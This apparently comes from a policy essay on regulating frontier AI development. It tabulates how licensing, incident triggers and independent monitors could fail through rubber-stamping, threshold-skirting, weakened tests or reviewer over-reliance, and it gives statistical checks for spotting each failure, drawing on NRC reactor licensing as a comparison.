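| Design | How it could fail | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Officials approve whatever they receive | No refusals or added conditions; most decisions on the last permitted day |
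| Licence | Developers stay just below the threshold | Many declared runs at 90 to 99 per cent of the limit |
| Licence | Developers weaken the tests | Requests to change a test soon after a bad result |
| Triggers | Developers stop looking for problems | Less testing for the same compute; outsiders find breaches first |
| Triggers | Managers argue that an event doesn't count | Long gaps between an internal alert and the report to the state |
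| Both ends | The monitor depends on the developer | Few holds; monitors leave for jobs at the companies they watched |
| Both ends | Each reviewer relies on the other | Release reviews that repeat the monitor's conclusions without new tests |
| Both ends | The developer never applies for release | Growing internal use of a model whose application does not arrive |

A regulator that has never refused an application may still be careful. If it would refuse 5 per cent of applications, it has about a 13 per cent chance of approving 40 in a row. That chance falls below 5 per cent only after about 60 approvals, which would take three years at 20 applications a year. A high approval rate can also be a good sign, because weak applicants may have dropped out earlier. About nine in ten applications to sell a drug succeed, but most drugs that enter human trials never get that far. A quicker test would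 be to send the regulator a few applications with deliberate faults and see whether its staff find them.

Runs just below a threshold are easier to detect. If ten declared runs fall within 10 per cent of the limit on either side, chance alone would put roughly half of them above it. The probability that one or none would be above it by chance is about 1 per cent. If only one is above, the regulator should check whether the developers are splitting or trimming runs, and lower the threshold if they are.

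Changes to tests need more judgement. The number of tests at Vogtle 3 fell by more than half because some of the originals were badly written or unsuitable, without any sign that the NRC had lowered its standards. The way a change is handled should depend on when and why the developer asks for it. The officials who approved a test can approve a new one if the developer asks before there is a result. If the developer asks after a bad result, somebody else should decide, and the developer should have to run both tests and file both scores.

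Adding a second reviewer can achieve much less than expected if the two rely on each other. If the monitor catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and the release review catches 80 per cent of the rest, 4 per cent get through. If release officials relax because the monitor has already cleared the model, and catch only half of what it missed, 10 per cent get through. The state could discourage such reliance by having the release team finish its own tests before it reads the monitor's report.

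Short deadlines make all these failures more likely if the agency loses the people who can meet them. The NRC is trying to decide faster while its staff shrinks. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were the most experienced and that "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. An AI agency would find it harder to keep its experts, because the companies it regulates would be offering them jobs. If it starts to miss deadlines, cases will in effect be decided by the default rules instead of by its staff, so it should publish how often that happens.
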